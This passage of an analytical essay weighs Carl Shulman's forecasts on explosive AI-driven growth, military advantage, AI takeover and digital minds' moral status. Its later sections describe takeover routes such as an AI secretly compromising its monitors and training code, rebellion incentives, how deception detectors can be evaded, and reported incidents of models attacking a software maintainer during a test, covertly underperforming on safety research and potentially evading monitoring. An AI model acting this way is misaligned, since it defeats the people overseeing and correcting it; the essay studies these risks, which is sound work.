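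This answers the comparison with animals better than it answers the worry about supply chains. A duckweed plant makes all its own parts from water, air and a few minerals, whereas a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, and the slowest of them can delay the rest. Shulman accepted that a process that takes a fixed amount of time, such as growing a crystal, could set a limit, but he said he had looked for one and had not found a good candidate.

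The growth he described could not last long on Earth. Humanity uses about 10^13 watts, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of that would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 artificial brains at the human brain's 20 watts each. That is only about a thousand times present use, or ten doublings. Nuclear power would not allow much more, because its waste heat would eventually make the planet too hot for people. Shulman expected industry to then move into space, where he estimated that about two billion times as much solar energy is available as reaches Earth.

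### Why has growth not risen already?

Wiblin asked how likely it was that such a transition would happen, or at least clearly begin, within 20 years. Shulman replied, "I think that's more likely than not." This is his most definite forecast about the economy, and it runs to 2044.

Shulman argued that growth had not yet picked up, even with the change so close, because computers had so far done only a narrow range of tasks. They replaced the clerks who once did arithmetic by hand, but a billion times more arithmetic was not worth a billion times those clerks' wages, because everything else stayed scarce. He estimated that each doubling of the world's computing power had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. He expected this to rise towards a full doubling or more as AI learned to do more kinds of work.

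The number of chips also mattered. Adding 10 million H100s a year to a world with 8 billion human brains would increase total computation by about one part in 800, even if the software were as efficient as a brain. Slow growth in 2024 is therefore consistent with his view, but it is equally consistent with the view that AI will never cause rapid growth. He did not predict that growth would reach a given rate by a particular year.

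### The slowest task

Economists usually define explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year, which doubles it in a little over two and a half years. This threshold is lower than Shulman's, but most economists doubt that AI will achieve even this, and Shulman considered the Baumol effect their most important reason. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its products get cheap and its share of spending shrinks, so the parts that have not improved come to dominate the economy. Farming, for example, once employed most people but is now so productive that further improvements add little to national income.

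He replied that many versions of this objection implicitly assume that the AI has failed. One example is the claim that firms would still need human managers or salespeople. People learn those jobs, and the question was about AI that can learn any job a person can. He said that some economists had changed their minds once they considered that case, while others answered that it was too far from existing technology to be interesting. He also pointed out that incomes have risen enormously since the Industrial Revolution even though farming shrank as a share of the economy.

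He recommended a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), that quantifies the objection. They imagine an economy in which every task is necessary and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. AI then does 90% of the tasks at almost no cost, and all the workers move to the remaining 10%, giving those tasks ten times as many workers. With a middling assumption about how strongly tasks depend on each other, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 30% a year if this happened within about 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50.

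The result depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI can automate. On the same assumptions, automating half of all tasks raises output only fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume nearly unlimited AI labour, although they estimated that the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, so they are much less confident than Shulman. They thank him for feedback, and Open Philanthropy, which he advised, supported the work, so their agreement with him is not entirely independent.

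*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the strongest recent case on the other side. Jones and Tonetti calculate from American data that 87% of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. Automation has therefore been the main source of growth, as Shulman's argument would suggest. But in their model, each task that humans still do is a "weak link" that limits total output. Unlimited software, for example, would make an economy that spends 2% of its income on software only about 2% richer. If automation continues at its historical pace, the growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in the model, but not until about 2060.

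That last result shows that the disagreement is about how long the last tasks will take to automate, since Shulman and Jones and Tonetti all have models in which growth explodes once machines do everything. Jones and Tonetti base their projected pace on past automation, which would be a poor guide if AI learned most remaining jobs within a few years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this criticism, noting that growth in their fastest case reaches 13% by 2040 and predicting at least 30%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate full automation of software research with only 5% automation elsewhere, and growth explodes within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that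 if even one essential physical task remains impossible to automate, people keep working however much computing power there is. Shulman would reject that premise, because human bodies show that a machine of their size and power consumption can do the work. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell who is right about the pace.

### Rules, chips and nannies

Shulman thought nuclear power, which many governments have restricted, was a misleading guide to whether they would forbid the expansion. A country that rejects nuclear power pays slightly more for electricity, whereas one that rejected an automated economy might be a hundred times poorer than its neighbours and unable to defend itself. One willing host, such as the United Arab Emirates, could grow so quickly that others would follow. Erdil and Besiroglu also judge it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They cite England's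 attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving, which smugglers defeated. Still, a small country would need advanced chips from a handful of firms, and the United States already restricts their export. Shulman accepted that the great powers could agree to slow the expansion, and hoped they would.

Chip factories take years to build, partly, Shulman argued, because manufacturers fear being left with idle plants and need time to train engineers. Guaranteed demand and unlimited AI engineers would weaken both reasons. TSMC had said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman expected a larger share. TSMC reported a share in the mid-teens for 2024, about four years early, so he was right that the company had underestimated demand.

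People may also prefer to deal with other people. Shulman gave the example of childcare, where a robot could be patient, expert and available all night once the technology matured. He added that in a world where everybody is rich, a human nanny would give up an hour of leisure for every hour worked, and few parents would do the same job for another family in exchange. He probably underrates how much people value a relationship with a person for its own sake. But even a strong preference for human carers would affect what households buy more than how many power stations, robots or weapons a country can make.

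### A year's lead

Military power was one of the main reasons he cared about doubling times. In the 1991 Gulf War, he noted, a few decades' advantage in guidance and sensors had produced casualty ratios of hundreds to one. An automated economy would produce more weapons as well as better ones. It could build drones the size of insects or mice, too many for human pilots to control, and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Small drones might also slip into a rival's territory to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. A country one or two years behind might then lose its ability to retaliate, and with it the deterrent that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. He had made the same point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), saying that a major power left out of the expansion would be "helpless".

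The leader might not need to attack, because most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on oceans and other places that no state owns. If robots double 12 times in a year, their number grows 4,096-fold, and they could already be occupying the Moon and the asteroids when a rival acquires the same technology. The rival would have equal knowledge but nowhere left to expand, and the gap could become permanent. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory in space, but Shulman doubted that this would necessarily stop a country from building there.

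The figure of 4,096 assumes a doubling every month. The advantage from a given lead shrinks very quickly if doublings take longer:

| Doubling time | Growth during a one-year lead | Growth during a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |

If output doubled every year, as current production methods might allow, a country with a one-year lead would be only twice as large as its rival when the rival began to grow. That lead would not obviously overcome a nuclear arsenal, since a few surviving submarines could still destroy the leader's cities. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might also threaten to use it first. Shulman recognised this danger and argued that the two sides should be able to agree on limits in advance, because each would fear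 helplessness more than it would value dominance.

### The score so far

Most of these claims are conditional forecasts. No AI can yet do nearly all human work, so nobody can observe how fast an economy run by such systems would double or whether deterrence would survive that growth. The physical economy shows no sign that the acceleration has begun. World output grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022, and according to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's robots most recently took six years to double in number.

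Production of humanoid robots is growing from almost nothing. Industry estimates for 2025 range from ten to twenty thousand robots, compared with the billion a year that Shulman imagined from converted car factories. Prices have moved faster than output. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but it can't do a factory worker's job. That limitation is consistent with what Shulman told Wiblin in 2024, that the lack of good control software heavily limited robotics.

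He did better on markets. Patel asked him in 2023 why, if explosive growth was coming, investors had not priced it in. Shulman admitted that his view contradicted the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors can know. He thought investors were still catching up, and that the valuations of AI companies and chip makers would move first. Nvidia was then worth about $1 trillion, and it passed $5 trillion in October 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from under $30 billion to $500 billion over roughly the same period. Nvidia's annual revenue rose even faster than its valuation, from about $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to more than $200 billion three years later. So investors had underestimated demand for AI hardware, as he said. But they could pay these prices without believing in explosive growth. Shulman had argued that if they did believe in it,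 AI companies would make up a large fraction of the world's investments.

Shulman said interest rates would rise in the coming years, because nobody should lend capital for a few percent if it can double within a year. He gave no date, but expected this to happen after the rise in valuations, once investors noticed an intelligence explosion under way in software. The inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year American government bonds was about 1.5% when he spoke and moved between roughly 1.5% and 2.5% until the end of 2025, with no lasting rise. Even a larger rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because government borrowing and central banks also affect these yields.

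## What did he expect of AI takeover and of AIs' moral status?

Fast growth benefits people only if they keep control of the machines that produce it. In his early papers on this problem, Shulman examined how rival states could agree to be careful and what would make an AI with its own goals cooperate with people.

### The reasons to race

In the 2000s several writers wanted governments to slow AI development to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competing countries would never manage this, citing the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman considered how AI differs from nuclear weapons. He and Armstrong developed the argument two years later.

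Even a year's lead could bring a military advantage, which gives governments an incentive to race. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years have happened before. A government that understood this would push research hard, either to win or because it didn't trust a rival with so much power.

But an AI race also endangers the winner. Manhattan Project scientists calculated that a nuclear test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so they never had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of killing everyone. AI developers might face that choice. The winner would keep most of the gains from speed while everybody shared the risk of an accident, and the governments least worried about accidents would tend to lead.

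This shared danger could also make agreement possible. Countries can live with one more nuclear power because deterrence protects them, whereas a single uncontrolled intelligence explosion would threaten every state. Shulman and Armstrong thought a treaty could allow slower, safer development and share the benefits, and that early AI systems might help enforce it. But they expected verification to be very hard. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and specialised plants, while AI seemed to require only researchers and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor across whole countries. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish.

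Verification now looks easier than they expected, because the most capable models come from enormous data centres that use chips from a few suppliers. By 2023 Shulman was saying that large server farms are easy to identify and that the supply chain offers an opportunity for global regulation. Governments may still not want to pay for inspections. Mauricio Baker, whose *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) uses nuclear inspections as a model for AI treaties, judges that states are less willing to accept costly checks on AI while AI security is a low priority for them.

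### When would an AI rebel?

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. "Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy", a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it avoids trucks because it can't deliver the coffee if one destroys it.

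Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might lose a fight with humanity. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the AI, a failed rebellion 0, and cooperation c. If its chance of winning is p, rebelling is worth p on average, so it should rebel only if p is greater than c.

The result depends on what the AI wants. If it values every extra unit of resources equally, and people offer it a millionth of what it could seize, c is one in a million and almost any chance of success justifies rebellion. If its wants are modest, the same offer might give it 99% of the value of victory, and it would rebel only if it were more than 99% sure of winning. Shulman therefore suggested that developers who can't make AI reliably safe should at least build systems that can be satisfied with few resources, and make credible promises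 to reward cooperation. He later proposed, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, giving early systems an aversion to gambles, since they might not yet have the concepts needed to specify what their designers want.

The protection disappears as AI grows stronger and p approaches 1. It also requires developers to choose what an AI wants, which they can do only roughly with modern training, and the AI has to believe the promise. Shulman pointed out in 2023 that the threat of destruction also might not deter an AI. Training constantly creates and discards copies, so the goals that survive it probably don't include keeping any particular copy alive.

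### One in four or one in five

In June 2023 Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the chance of a forcible AI takeover was "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. He meant AI overthrowing the world's governments by force or trickery, and excluded futures in which people willingly share power with AIs. He added that a takeover had a big chance of killing everyone.

Shulman recalled that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of AI takeover at 10%, partly because he expected far more time to build a movement and prepare. He had hoped for 40 or 50 years, but after only about 15, AI was already advancing very fast. His 2023 estimate was well above the typical expert's. He cited surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at 5%.

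Shulman described several routes to takeover, and put loss of control over computers first. Every other safeguard is software: the program that trains the AI, the monitors that watch it, and the tools that inspect its internals. An AI that secretly controlled the machines running them could make every test look good. People would then keep giving it chips, factories and robots, believing they had solved the safety problem. By the time it acted openly, it might control most of the world's industry and armed forces.

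Other methods could matter if the AI moved before automated industry existed. Biological weapons depend more on knowledge than on large factories, so an AI might threaten to use them to stop governments from shutting it down. It might also offer technology to countries that were losing the race in return for land, equipment and protection. Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies who hated the Aztecs did most of the fighting and were later subjugated themselves. He did not think any of these methods would be sure to work. Persuasion, for example, was no "magic weapon", and the AI's dependence on large data centres would make it vulnerable at first.

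### Why he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky

Shulman told Patel that Yudkowsky put the chance of being killed in a takeover at 95%, 98% or higher. Shulman's own figure was lower, partly because training an AI differs from policing people. If people check a thousand random actions by an AI and train against the bad ones, they change every copy of the next version, whereas police who catch one crime in a million give criminals little reason to change.

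Checking a sample of an AI's actions works well against common misbehaviour. If an AI misbehaves in 1% of its actions, a sample of a thousand will almost certainly include an example. If it misbehaves in one action in a million, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and if it waits for a situation its trainers never create, the sample will not include any misbehaviour. Shulman proposed building test situations that look to the AI like safe opportunities to rebel. He accepted that an AI might still learn to be honest except when it was extremely sure that nobody could catch it.

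He also hoped that early systems would not have formed bad motives. Human brains learn from rewards, yet many people would refuse a machine that stimulated their reward system directly, because they have come to care about their children or other things in the world. An AI might similarly come to value honesty itself instead of the reward for appearing honest. Developers could then use it to help make the next system safe. Shulman didn't think the AI had to be perfect. Yudkowsky accepted that human brain emulations would offer a good chance of success, so an AI about as trustworthy as a very ethical person might be enough.

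His third hope was an AI lie detector. He argued that nothing has shaped a network's internals to resist inspection, and that researchers can produce unlimited examples to practice on. They can train an AI to hide a flaw in a program, record where the flaw is, and look for internal signals that accompany the deception. They can then train the AI against the detector to see whether the AI learns to evade it.

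Shulman put the chance of avoiding AI takeover at about 75%. He attributed roughly half of that to reasonable precautions taken in advance, and the other half to a "genuinely terrifying" period of months in which people would extract safety research from AIs they could not fully trust.

Yudkowsky had already answered much of this in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that developers can train an AI only in situations where failure is survivable, and must then hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where it could take control. He added that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The coffee example also suggests that if deception would help an AI reach its goal, removing one deceptive habit leaves the reason to deceive in place, and a capable planner may find another way.

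### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Experiments on lie detectors support both men. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained a simple detector on a language model's internal activity. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversation. Cundy and Gleave, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), ran something close to the experiment Shulman had wanted, using a detector to help decide which answers to reward. Under some conditions the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The model became honest when the detector was accurate enough or when training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

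Detectors can therefore help, but developers would need to know in advance that theirs was good enough. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that, without a breakthrough, neither reading a model's internals nor studying its behaviour is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a less resource-intensive check, in which researchers insert an answer such as "yes" as the model's own response and test whether it registers internally as a lie. It is not yet known whether this is practical.

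In a 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. An incident in July 2026 made that less reassuring. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and reported no resulting harm.

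The institute's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes researchers' replays of the scenario. The model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real, uninvolved person, although it often said that such an attack would be harmful when they asked it separately. This behaviour counts against the hope that training had already made honesty a firm rule, though it was not an attempt to seize power. Newer Claude models attacked less often and were more likely to say that they were in a test. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests, an ambiguity that Shulman expected to be hard to resolve.

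He looks more clearly wrong about deliberate underperformance, which he called "relatively unlikely", though he said researchers should test for it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it would improve AI. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The cause seems to involve the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, not a plan to take over. Shulman's claim was about an AI rewarded directly for good performance, and OpenAI did not establish exactly what its training had rewarded. But his plan for the most dangerous months depends on AI doing honest safety work, so this failure matters more to the plan than most would.

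His emphasis on computer security holds up better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and that AI did most of the work. People chose those targets, but the case shows how useful AI has become for breaking into computers. In October 2026 METR reported several ways OpenAI's internal AI agents could have avoided the system monitoring them.

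METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to safeguards and training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The absence of a takeover is therefore still weak evidence about whether Shulman's methods would work on stronger systems. His 20–25% estimate cannot be scored, but the evidence supports his worries more than his confidence that training would resolve them.

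### When to pause

Shulman told Wiblin in 2024 that a pause would do much more good later, once AI was automating its own improvement. If the most dangerous stage would last two months, a six-month pause then would give safety researchers four times as long to work on the systems that matter. The same six months added to a ten-year run-up would give them only 5% more time, and they would spend it on weaker systems.

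He also expected governments to be more willing to act once AI's power was obvious, and he thought an early voluntary pause might rule out a later one. He therefore did not support AI companies pausing on their own, and saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to the critical period.

The main objection is that the clear evidence may arrive too late, or never. In Shulman's takeover scenario, the AI has compromised the monitors, so all the reports are good. Treaties and inspections take years to set up, but he thought the critical stage might last months. The rewards for breaking an agreement would also be highest during that stage. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before human-level AI could be more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, governments may never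 agree that the moment to stop has come.

Shulman's answer was to produce the evidence earlier, through experiments that show AIs planning to deceive or to seize control of their own rewards. Rival governments could check such results for themselves, which would also help convince each that the other was worried. This makes a late pause more plausible, but only if governments build the means to enforce it in advance. Someone can accept his timing argument and still think the preparations should start now.

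### Sharing the world with digital minds

Shulman told Patel that people should give AIs moral consideration as time goes on and aim for a joint society of humans and AIs. He did not want people to keep control by treating AIs as property forever. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked through some of the difficulties in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Digital minds are AI systems or brain emulations that might have experiences or interests of their own.

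Shulman and Bostrom argued that some digital minds could gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. These minds could need few resources to run, live through more experience in each hour, and have a greater capacity for pleasure or stronger preferences. As a rough illustration, humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person, enough for 120 minds that each use 20 watts, as a human brain does. If each mind also had ten times a person's well-being, that energy would support 1,200 times as much welfare. Under a moral theory that simply adds up welfare, people should then give such minds nearly all their resources.

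They suggested a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This achieves almost all the welfare possible under the adding-up theory. Given Shulman's expectations of growth, it could also leave humans extremely rich, since 0.01% of the solar energy he thought available in space is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The argument assumes that digital minds can have experiences and that their welfare is comparable with ours, and both assumptions are disputed. Humans would also need some guarantee that the digital minds would respect their share.

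Copying also creates a political problem. If a single AI's copies doubled every month, they would outnumber humanity in less than three years. If such minds could reproduce freely and each had one vote, existing citizens could not expect to keep any influence.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman thought that existing AI systems might have some small degree of moral status, and they recommended cheap precautions. They said large AI companies should make somebody responsible for their systems' interests, and should store the systems so that later generations could restore and compensate them. They thought even a misaligned AI might deserve compensation for the restrictions that public safety requires. This resembles Shulman's 2010 proposal to reward cooperation, but it is motivated by fairness as well as safety.

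These recommendations have done well as predictions of what a careful company might do. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on AI welfare in 2024 and announced a research programme on it in April 2025. That August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the weights, or learned parameters, of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The papers may have contributed to these decisions, which are therefore better evidence of influence than of foresight. But Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, and that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous.

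Surveys show that the question has reached the public, though without the sympathy hoped for in the papers. Dreksler and colleagues, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans when AI would have subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. More people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. In a 2023 survey that Anthis and colleagues reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning its development.

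Some American legislators have started to rule such rights out. Utah passed a law in 2024 that prevents its government from recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. Bostrom and Shulman were right that the status of digital minds would become a practical question before anyone could settle whether they have experiences. No government has yet had to answer their harder questions about votes, reproduction and the division of resources, which depend on people recognising digital minds as having interests.
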